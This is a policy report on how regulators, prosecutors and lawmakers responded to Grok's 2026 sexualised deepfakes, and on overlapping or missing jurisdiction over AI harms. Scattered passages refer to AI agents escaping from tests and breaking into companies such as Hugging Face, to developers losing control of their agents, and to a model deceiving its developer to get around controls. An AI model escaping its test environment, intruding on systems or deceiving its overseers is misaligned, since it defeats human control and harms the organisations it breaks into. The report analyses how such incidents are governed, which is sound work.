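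The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of them apparently of children. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 as a minimum for child sexual abuse material. The estimate doesn't support that, because legal definitions differ and a sexualised picture of a child in swimwear may not meet all of them.

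On 9 January X limited image requests on the platform to paying users. About a week later it said that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The promised protection therefore depended on local law. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images.

### Britain's online safety regulator

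Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. These duties concern a platform's systems, so Ofcom can find a violation without proving who made each image. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

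The Act covers Grok only in part. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could examine images shared on X, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Act does not apply to a chatbot if its users cannot interact with one another through it, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover most images that the chatbot makes privately for one user. If those images are pornographic, the provider must check users' ages, which protects children who might see the images but not the people shown in them.

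Ofcom had power over the platform if someone made a sexualised image of a colleague on X, where others could see it, but not if the same person made it in the Grok app and kept it to themselves, though the colleague might be just as distressed to learn of it. Criminal law covered more of these private cases from 6 February, when creating or requesting such an image became an offence in Britain. That offence is aimed mainly at the person who types the request.

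Ofcom narrowed its investigation in October. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some age-restricted pornography on X had been visible to users who had not proved their age. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings. The fault was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom is still examining whether X met its duties on illegal content, which cover intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, in which it would tell X what it thinks the company did wrong.

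### Why EU platform law applied

The European Commission ordered X in early January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission could use that law because X was already designated a "very large online platform", as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes. Such platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

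Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok, because it is either part of X or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate service whose risks are not X's responsibility. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

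The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists another duty that may be easier to enforce. A platform must send the Commission a special risk report before it introduces a feature with a critical impact on its risks. Whether X sent one is a simple question of fact, but X could dispute that the impact was critical.

The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. Its previous DSA case against X, over other violations, took about two years to reach a fine of 120 million euros. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. Vergnolle argues that failing to enforce the law here would be a bad sign for disputes over disinformation or addictive design, where it is much less clear what is illegal.

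### Data protection

A recognisable photograph of a living person is personal data, and so is an altered version of it. Data protection law therefore applies whether Grok showed someone naked or in a bikini, and whether or not anyone posted the result. The main question is whether the company had a lawful basis for using the picture, so it does not matter that no hacker was involved.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining Grok's development as well as its use, including whether the companies built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It could therefore examine xAI, which Ofcom had been unable to investigate for creating the images.

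Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed on 17 February. It is the EU's lead data protection regulator for X because X's European company is in Dublin. Since 2025 it had been examining whether X could lawfully train Grok on Europeans' posts. The maximum fine is £17.5 million in Britain and 20 million euros in the EU, or in either case 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The companies could argue that their users chose the photographs and asked for the edits. A December 2025 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice makes that defence harder. An anonymous user of a Romanian online marketplace had posted a woman's photographs in a false advertisement for sexual services, and the court held the marketplace itself responsible under data protection law. Grok's developer arguably had a larger role than that marketplace, since its own system made the images.

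### Prosecutors, blocks and a Californian letter

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over other matters, and added suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images and sexual deepfakes to the investigation. On 3 February police searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk for a voluntary interview in April. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Only this criminal investigation is known to have led to a search, though prosecutors will have to prove that someone at the company knowingly took part.

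California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop making and distributing the images. He relied on state laws against sexual deepfakes and child abuse material and on the Unfair Competition Law, but only a court could have enforced the demand.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, as Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports. Indonesia acted on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Indonesia's digital minister called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Both governments restored access within about a month, after the company promised safeguards. Blocking worked quickly because it required no finding about X's internal systems, but it prevented lawful uses of Grok and did not remove images already in circulation.

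No human rights court became involved in the case, even though it was labelled a "human rights" matter. A victim would struggle to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that her government had failed to protect her if she could report a crime, complain to a privacy regulator and sue.

### Were the AI Act's rules available?

In January 2026 the AI Act was of little use against these images. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. An image generator is not normally a "high-risk" system under the Act, and the list of banned practices did not mention sexual images. The duty to label deepfakes did not yet apply, and labels would have helped little, because an image in which Grok has removed a woman's clothes humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

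EU lawmakers were already revising the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to simplify it, and they added an outright ban on the practice. Parliament and the governments reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), and adopted the law on 8 July. The ban has applied since 2 December.

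### What the new ban covers

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the ban's two provisions. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

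A provider violates the ban if it sells a system intended for making such material. A general-purpose product like Grok is more likely to fall under an alternative test, which has two parts:

- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

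Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test for fully nude images. Users got them with ordinary requests, so the outcome was easy to reproduce. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A small team does not prove that safeguards were inadequate, but it would be unlikely to help the defence.

However, the ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outrage. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines intimate parts as, for example, genitals and exposed buttocks or female breasts. It leaves out realistic images of partly undressed people if these parts remain covered. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, which would probably be outside the ban. The "minimal attire"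 that AI Forensics counted is also a much wider category than the one in the ban. A person shown in a picture that the ban does not cover would have to rely on data protection or national law.

The ban also does little about individual users. A "deployer" of an AI system violates it only by using the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo therefore falls under criminal law. A separate EU directive gives governments until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such deepfakes.

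National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. The AI Office would probably handle Grok because the same company makes the model and the product. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a think tank that UA.News cites, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators. The Commission first used an older platform law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it sent DSA information requests to Google, Apple and Meta about undressing apps on their services.

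Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. She has a good case about X, since the DSA already required it to deal with these risks. But the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large services, so they don't cover small undressing websites. The ban adds the most for those websites, though their operators may also be the hardest to find and fine.

### Speed, force and redress

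The table counts days from 25 December 2025, when AI Forensics' sample begins.

| Forum | Legal label | Speed | Binding power | Redress for the person depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian government | Human rights and dignity | 16 days to block | Blocking | None directly |
| Ofcom | Online safety | 18 days to investigation | Fines, orders to change systems; blocking through a court | Removal duties, no compensation |
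| California's attorney general | Sexual deepfakes, unfair competition | 20 days to investigation | Penalties and orders through a court | Mostly indirect |
| European Commission | Platform's systemic risks | 32 days to case | Fines, binding commitments | Compensation only through national courts |
| Paris prosecutors | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes | 40 days to search | Searches, criminal charges | Victims can claim damages in a criminal case |
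| British privacy regulator | Use of personal data | 40 days to investigation | Fines, orders on data use | Complaint; compensation through courts |
| Irish privacy regulator | Use of personal data | 54 days to inquiry | Fines, orders on data use | Complaint; compensation through courts |
| EU lawmakers | Prohibited AI practice | 342 days to start of ban | Fines, removal from the market | Complaint or court action, for later violations |

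X announced its main restrictions before any of the regulators in the table had found a violation. Blocks, investigations and bad publicity all came in the same two weeks, so we cannot tell which led the company to act. The early pressure helped potential victims more than people whose images were already online.

The people in the images probably wanted them taken down before anything else. Since May 2026 an American law, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Grok images first spread, and spread fastest, in January, four months before the platforms had this duty.

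People depicted in the images depend on the courts for compensation. Several people have sued xAI in the United States, and Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that the company failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued in New York in January over images that Grok had made of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that she had accepted terms of service requiring her to bring her claims there.

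## What happens when several bodies claim the same harm, or none does?

Part of the dispute between St. Clair and xAI is over which court should hear it, and American judges have rules for deciding that. Regulators in different countries have far fewer such rules. California's attorney general and the British privacy regulator can each investigate Grok's images without the other's permission. International law has rules for conflicts between treaties, but lawyers developed them for a somewhat different problem.

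### When treaties conflict

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a study of how trade law, environmental law, human rights law and other specialised fields were growing apart. Koskenniemi (2006), in *Fragmentation of International Law*, set out the tools lawyers use when rules from different fields collide. Four of them matter here:

- A specific rule takes priority over a general one.
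- A later treaty takes priority over an earlier one on the same subject, as long as the same states are parties to both.
- Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. This covers binding decisions of the Security Council.
- Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of other relevant international rules that apply between the parties.

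Suppose a trade agreement bars a government from demanding a company's source code, as several recent ones do with some exceptions, and a later AI treaty obliges the same government to inspect frontier models. It is hard to say which rule is more specific, since one covers source code and the other frontier models. The later treaty would prevail between states that had joined both, but not against a trading partner that had stayed out of the AI treaty. Article 103 of the UN Charter would give the inspections priority only if the Security Council had ordered them. The most promising approach is probably to read the trade agreement's exceptions broadly enough to allow the inspections. The International Law Commission's *Conclusions of the work of the Study Group* (2006) favour this kind of reading, which tries to reconcile the obligations before ranking them.

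None of this determines whether a trade panel or an AI body should hear the case. The Commission left that question out of its study because it thought institutions were best placed to settle the limits of their own powers.

### Three forums for one nuclear plant

Koskenniemi's main example of the problem was the MOX Plant at Sellafield, on the English coast of the Irish Sea, which made nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution from the plant and brought two sets of proceedings against Britain. A third forum then claimed jurisdiction over the dispute.

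The first case was about commercially sensitive passages that Britain had removed before publishing two consultants' reports on the economic case for the plant. Ireland claimed a right to see the passages under a 1992 convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* explains. In 2003 the arbitrators rejected the claim because they did not think the passages were the kind of environmental information the convention covered.

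Ireland brought its pollution claim under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, before a separate arbitral tribunal. While that tribunal was being set up, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the plant from opening. In December 2001 the Tribunal declined, but told the two governments to cooperate and exchange information. It also said that similar rules in different treaties can differ in meaning, because each treaty has its own context and purpose.

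In 2003 the arbitrators suspended Ireland's pollution case against Britain because the EU's Court of Justice might have exclusive power to decide it. The European Commission then sued Ireland. edie's *Commission v Ireland (Case C-459/03)* reports that in May 2006 the Court held that Ireland had breached its European obligations by taking Britain to arbitration. As EU members, both countries had promised to bring disputes about European law only to European institutions. Ireland withdrew its claim, and no court ever decided whether the plant was polluting the sea unlawfully.

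The four tools would have done little for Ireland, because Britain could have obeyed all the treaties at once. Each required some form of environmental protection or openness. The dispute about forums ended only because both governments had already accepted a court with exclusive jurisdiction. Australia and the United States have not accepted any such court for a dispute over an AI agent.

### Consultation and second fines in the EU

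Most conflicts over frontier AI will involve regulators rather than treaties, and the EU has the most developed rules for handling such conflicts. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a decision by Germany's competition authority to restrict how Facebook combined its users' data. The authority had based its finding of market abuse partly on a breach of data protection law, which other regulators enforce.

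The Court allowed this, but with conditions. A competition authority may examine data protection law where it needs to, but cannot depart from a decision the responsible data protection authority has made. It must consult the data protection authority if that authority is investigating the same terms, or if that authority has not yet looked at them and the competition authority thinks they are unlawful. The competition authority may have to wait for an answer, but can carry on if none comes within a reasonable time.

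The judgment concerned national authorities, but *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal European Papers, suggests that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission. To show that an AI agent's break-in was a "serious incident", the Commission's AI Office might need to argue that the agent had breached data protection rights. If the reasoning does apply, the Office would then probably have to consult the data protection authority already handling the case.

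The same facts can also lead to two fines. In the case behind the CJEU's *bpost* judgment (2022), Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost 2.3 million euros over a discount scheme. A court cancelled that fine, but the competition authority had separately fined bpost about 37 million euros over the same scheme. The company invoked its right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights not to be tried or punished twice for the same offence.

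Davio and Gambardella (2022) regard the judgment as a significant development of that right. The Court held that an offence is the same if the facts are the same, whatever legal label each authority gives them. But it also held that EU countries may limit the right, so a second fine is still possible under certain conditions. The two sets of rules must have different legitimate aims and be clear enough for a company to predict that both could apply. The authorities must coordinate their proceedings and bring them close together in time, and the total penalty must match the seriousness of the offence.

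In the Grok case, a fine under the Digital Services Act and another under data protection law could probably both stand, because the first law addresses the platform's systemic risks and the second its use of people's photographs, though the regulators would have to show that they had coordinated properly. When authorities fine a company over an AI system, the AI Act also requires them to consider any fine another authority has imposed for the same conduct. These protections apply only within the EU, so Britain or California could impose further penalties.

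For general-purpose models, the AI Act avoids much of the problem by giving the Commission exclusive power to enforce providers' duties, so a company does not face 27 national regulators with different views about the same model. The Commission's AI Office exercises this power, and national authorities can ask it to step in. But if the AI Office lacks staff or is reluctant to act, no national authority can enforce those duties in its place. The exclusive power covers only the AI Act, so a French or Irish data protection authority keeps all its powers over the same incident.

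### One break-in, several reports

European companies may have to report an incident before anyone has decided which authority should lead. The table lists the main duties that could follow from an AI agent's break-in, though one organisation will rarely have all of them.

| Rules | Who reports | Main recipient | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
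| NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Important service providers, including cloud companies | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices, for severe incidents and exploited flaws | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisation in control of the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
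| AI Act's Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure |

The victim has to report first, although the developer probably knows more about what the agent did. A cloud company might send its first warning before it knows that the intruder was an AI agent, and file it as an ordinary hack. The developer could report the same event to the AI Office four days later. Unless somebody compares the two reports, neither recipient will have a full account of the event.

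In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, through which companies could file several of these reports at once. The proposal covered the rules on cybersecurity, personal data and financial firms, but not incident reports under the AI Act. It would also extend the deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk. Lawmakers adopted the AI changes separately in July 2026. By early December there was no public sign that they had adopted the single entry point, and the plan allowed about 18 months after adoption to build it, so for now companies still have to file separately.

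A single entry point would save victims some work, but it wouldn't by itself create new reporting duties for developers or decide which authority investigates.

### Washington and the states

American states have passed many AI laws, and the Trump administration wants fewer of them. Valid federal law can displace state law on the same matter, which is called pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or that Congress meant only federal law to govern the field.

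In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* notes that the order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might conflict with the administration's aims. Mondaq's *Trump Issues Executive Order on AI Seeking to Curb State Regulation* points out that the order does not itself pre-empt state law, so companies still have to obey it.

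The task force can argue that existing federal law pre-empts a state law or that the state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that a leaked draft of the order criticised California's frontier AI law, but the final order named only Colorado. The commerce argument looks difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

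xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The new law, which the governor signed in May 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. Federal pressure may have contributed, although the governor had doubts about the original law from the start. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court would probably not treat the statement as binding in any case.

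Congress does have that authority. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft bill in June. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people who use AI and protections for children.

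California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive such a bill, since unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply generally. The bill would have more effect on incident reporting, where existing law seems weakest. A state that found the federal reporting duty inadequate could not add a stronger one.

That may change, because on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves her chances, though Trump could still veto the bill.

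Companies have a reasonable complaint about differing state laws. At a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, pointed to rules that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. His group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive, because it depends on its own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at the panel that three years is a very long time in AI.

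State governors have proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks, while states govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division works well for an AI system that screens tenants. An agent that escapes in California and breaks into a company in New York would be a federal matter under the proposal, but California's attorney general was the first to sue over such a case.

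### Agreements between agencies

Agencies within one country can also divide the work. In 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission agreed to split their competition inquiries into AI, with the department taking Nvidia and the Commission taking Microsoft and OpenAI. Research by Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, discussed on the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, examines tools such as consultation duties, joint rules and written agreements between American agencies whose powers overlap.

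This was fairly easy because either agency could have handled either company. After a break-in by an AI agent, the same two bodies have different jobs. The Commission cannot prosecute a crime, and the Justice Department's prosecutors do not write orders about misleading advertising. They can still usefully agree to share evidence and avoid interviewing the same engineers twice. Such agreements are usually unenforceable in court, so a victim could not use one to make either agency act.

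In Britain, the competition authority, the privacy regulator and Ofcom founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 as a standing arrangement, and the financial regulator joined a year later. The members publish joint research and work plans, and have run a shared advice service for companies with new products. The Forum cannot issue a fine or tell a member to take a case, and no member can lend its legal powers to another. It could help Ofcom and the privacy regulator coordinate over Grok, but it could not give Ofcom power over images that people made privately in the Grok app.

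On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A new regulator could close that gap if Parliament gave it direct power over chatbots. But unless Parliament also took powers away from the existing regulators, Britain would have one more body that could claim the same cases.

### Why every regulator might wait

All these arrangements depend on somebody wanting to act. Buzbee, an American law professor, argued in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) that a problem many bodies could regulate can end up regulated by none. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding animals while all share the damage. In a regulatory commons, officials neglect a shared problem because whoever takes it on bears the burden but has to share the credit.

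Urban sprawl is a good example. Towns, counties, states and federal agencies all affect it, but none of them controls it. Voters can't tell whose job it is, so an official who does nothing is unlikely to be blamed, while one who acts may fail because neighbouring authorities carry on as before. Buzbee therefore expected officials to prefer the status quo even when the social need was pressing. He also thought that theories that predict officials will regulate too much in order to claim credit work badly for such problems.

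A model from game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how waiting can get worse as the number of regulators grows. Say that each of *n* regulators gains *v* if anyone deals with a harm, and that acting costs a regulator *c*, which is less than *v*. A single regulator would always act. With two or more, each would like another to do it. If *w* is the chance that any one of them waits, then acting is worth *v − c*, and waiting is worth *v* times the chance that someone else acts:

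v − c = v(1 − wⁿ⁻¹), so w = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

If each of n regulators has a probability w of not acting, the chance that nobody acts is wⁿ. When the burden of acting is half the benefit, that chance is 25 per cent with two regulators and about 42 per cent with five. The model assumes that the regulators are identical and cannot talk to one another, so the percentages mean little for real agencies. But it shows that adding a regulator can make action less likely, even when every regulator wants the problem solved.

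### Overlap and underlap

Regulators can wait for one another only if each has the power to act, and sometimes none does. Jacob Gersen, a Harvard law professor, calls this lack of authority "underlap". He distinguishes whether a legislature gives power to one agency or several from whether it covers the whole subject or leaves part of it out. Overlap and underlap are easy to confuse, because a vague law may leave it unclear whether two agencies have authority or neither does.

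A legislature may leave the boundaries between agencies' powers vague on purpose. Agencies that want more power then have a reason to build expertise and claim authority, though they may also act before they are ready. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen 2014) examines more explicit ways of sharing power in the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Some provisions let either of two agencies enforce a rule, and others require one agency to get another's permission.

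Unreleased models that a company uses internally fall into a gap between regimes until an accident happens. While an AI agent stays inside the company's network, there is no intrusion for the police to investigate, no personal data breach and probably no injured consumer. The European Commission has said it would not apply the AI Act to tests that stay contained. If the agent escapes, half a dozen bodies may have jurisdiction, but inspecting the test environment would have been most useful before then.

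California comes closest to filling this gap. Its frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could easily fall outside both reporting requirements.

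Victims abroad have the opposite difficulty, because on paper they may have plenty of bodies to turn to. An Australian agency has a clear interest in the Medicare portal but needs help to get the evidence. American agencies can get the evidence, but they answer to American politicians and have limited staff. Each side can reasonably believe the other is better placed to act, much as Buzbee would predict. Congress has given the Federal Trade Commission powers to help foreign agencies and to act for some foreign victims, but those powers expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them.

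### Overlap as insurance

There is still a good case for having several regulators, because one may act on a harm that another ignores. If five agencies each have a 60 per cent chance of ignoring a harm, and they decide independently, the chance that all five ignore it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Overlap also makes it harder for a company to win over its regulators, since it would have to win over all of them.

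In the volunteer's dilemma, agencies wait for one another to act instead of deciding independently. Agencies with different missions have less reason to wait. For example, a Californian lawsuit over misleading statements does not give a data protection authority the better security it wants at a company that lost files.

The cases of 2026 mostly support the argument that overlapping authority is insurance against one body failing to act. California sued over the break-in at Hugging Face when no federal agency had, and Britain's privacy regulator could investigate xAI when Ofcom could not. If either country had relied on a single body, the result might well have been worse.

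But these were famous cases, and officials could expect plenty of credit for acting. Politicians now even compete for jurisdiction over AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Buzbee's argument applies better to harms that get little attention. Even several regulators can't act on incidents that none of them hears about, and when California sued, OpenAI had made public only a minority of the occasions on which it lost control of its agents.

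Lawmakers can keep the benefits of overlap while limiting how long one agency must wait for another. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking regulator can recommend that the federal consumer finance bureau take action against a large bank. If the bureau has not started a case within 120 days, the banking regulator can bring one itself. The "reasonable time" in the *Meta* judgment works in a similar way. Both depend on a legislature or court with authority over the two agencies, so an Australian regulator waiting for the Federal Trade Commission has no such deadline.

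## How do governments, regulators and companies choose among forums?

A government that is tired of waiting for another country's regulator can look for a different forum. Political scientists distinguish three ways of doing so:

- Forum shopping means choosing, among existing forums, the one expected to give the preferred result.
- Regime shifting means moving an issue into an institution that did not deal with it before, so as to change the rules.
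- Competitive regime creation means founding a new institution to challenge the rules or practice of existing ones.

A government can shop for a forum in a single dispute, but regime shifting and competitive regime creation usually take years and change which forums everyone else can choose from later.

### Shopping for a trade court

In 1996 the United States raised its tariffs on brooms made from broomcorn, which hurt Mexican manufacturers. *Choice of Jurisdiction in International Trade Disputes* treats the dispute as one that Mexico could have brought either under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) or at the WTO. Mexico chose NAFTA and won in 1998. The United States took Canada to the WTO over a tax on Canadian editions of foreign magazines and won in 1997.

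The simplest explanation is that each government chose the forum where it expected to win. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that complainants also think about later cases. A ruling can help a government sue other countries, but those countries may be able to use it too. On this theory, Mexico could use NAFTA to defend its broom makers without giving every other WTO member an argument against Mexico's own import restrictions. The United States would have wanted a WTO ruling that it could use against any member that protected its own publishers. The magazine case is weaker evidence because NAFTA largely exempted cultural industries, and the United States might have avoided it for that reason alone.

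AI regulators may make a similar calculation. For the European Commission, asking OpenAI for documents would be much less risky than fining it over a model that escaped from a test. If the Commission imposed a fine and lost in court, the judgment would limit its powers over every other developer.

The defendant can also affect the choice of forum. *Forum Shopping before International Tribunals* (Pauwelyn and Salles, 2009) describes a dispute in which Mexico claimed the right to sell more sugar to the United States and asked for a NAFTA panel. According to Mexico, the United States blocked the case by refusing to appoint panellists. Mexico retaliated with a tax on American soft drinks, which the United States challenged at the WTO. Mexico wanted NAFTA to decide the whole dispute, but the WTO ruled only on the tax and found it unlawful. The sugar claim was still undecided when Pauwelyn and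 Salles wrote. They disclose that one of them had drafted a brief for the Mexican sugar industry, but the sequence of events does not depend on their view of the ruling.

Some choices are less calculated and depend on which agency handles the problem. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) includes the specialisation of government agencies among the reasons for forum shopping. A patent office may take a problem to the World Intellectual Property Organization because its staff go there every year, while a trade ministry would take the same problem to the WTO.

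### Shifting a regime and founding a rival

Intellectual property is the standard example of regime shifting, and both rich and poor countries have tried it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) recounts how developed states resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property in the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where developing countries had a strong voice, and pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then the WTO. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, required WTO members to protect patents, including those on medicines, and members that refused could face trade sanctions.

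Developing countries and campaign groups then took their objections to bodies that dealt with public health, biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer 2009) uses this field to show how the strategy affects politics between and within countries. A health body cannot amend a trade agreement, but its members can pass resolutions and build support for a different reading of it. The developing countries had gone to these other bodies partly to change the rules of the WTO, whose members declared in 2001 that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

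UNCTAD itself began as a challenge to the GATT trade treaty, which developing countries thought mainly served rich exporters. These countries secured UNCTAD's creation in 1964 and used it to campaign for lower tariffs on poor countries' exports. GATT members agreed to allow these lower tariffs in 1971.

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, mention UNCTAD as an example of a wider pattern that includes both regime shifting and competitive regime creation. They set three conditions for this pattern: an institution with established rules must already exist, a dissatisfied coalition must turn to another institution, and the rules or practices of the two must conflict or differ significantly. A disagreement between two organs of the same institution, such as the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, does not count.

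They also explain when dissatisfaction leads to a challenge. A coalition first fails to change an institution from inside. If it has no realistic alternative, the institution stays as it is. If it has one and can credibly threaten to use it, the institution will normally change unless somebody vetoes the reform. A challenge therefore becomes possible when the threat is not believed or the reform is vetoed. Powerful states can threaten to leave more easily because they have more alternatives.

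Founding a rival institution can also make the threat believable. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that governments prove their resolve by accepting the burdens of a challenge, and that this can lead to a settlement between the old and new institutions. Cooperation suffers at first but may then improve in the long run.

### Hierarchy and differentiation

Political scientists who compare regime complexes use two measures, hierarchy and differentiation, to predict which strategy to expect in a particular field. Hierarchy is the degree to which some institutions accept the authority of others. To measure it, researchers ask whether one institution can direct the rest, and whether the governments that belong to several of them favour one. A powerful member state makes a field hierarchical only if its power affects how the institutions treat one another. Differentiation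 is the degree to which institutions do different jobs, or work in different regions, and so cannot replace one another.

Hierarchy reduces conflict between rules because lesser bodies adapt their rules to those of the leading one. Governments then have fewer lenient forums to turn to and less excuse for being unsure which rule applies, so they should comply more. But if negotiations in the leading body stall, dissatisfied governments have no alternative forum and may eventually build one.

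Forum shopping and regime shifting are also harder when institutions do different jobs, since a government cannot replace a body that inspects banks with one that writes accounting standards. Dissatisfied governments are then more likely to create a new institution.

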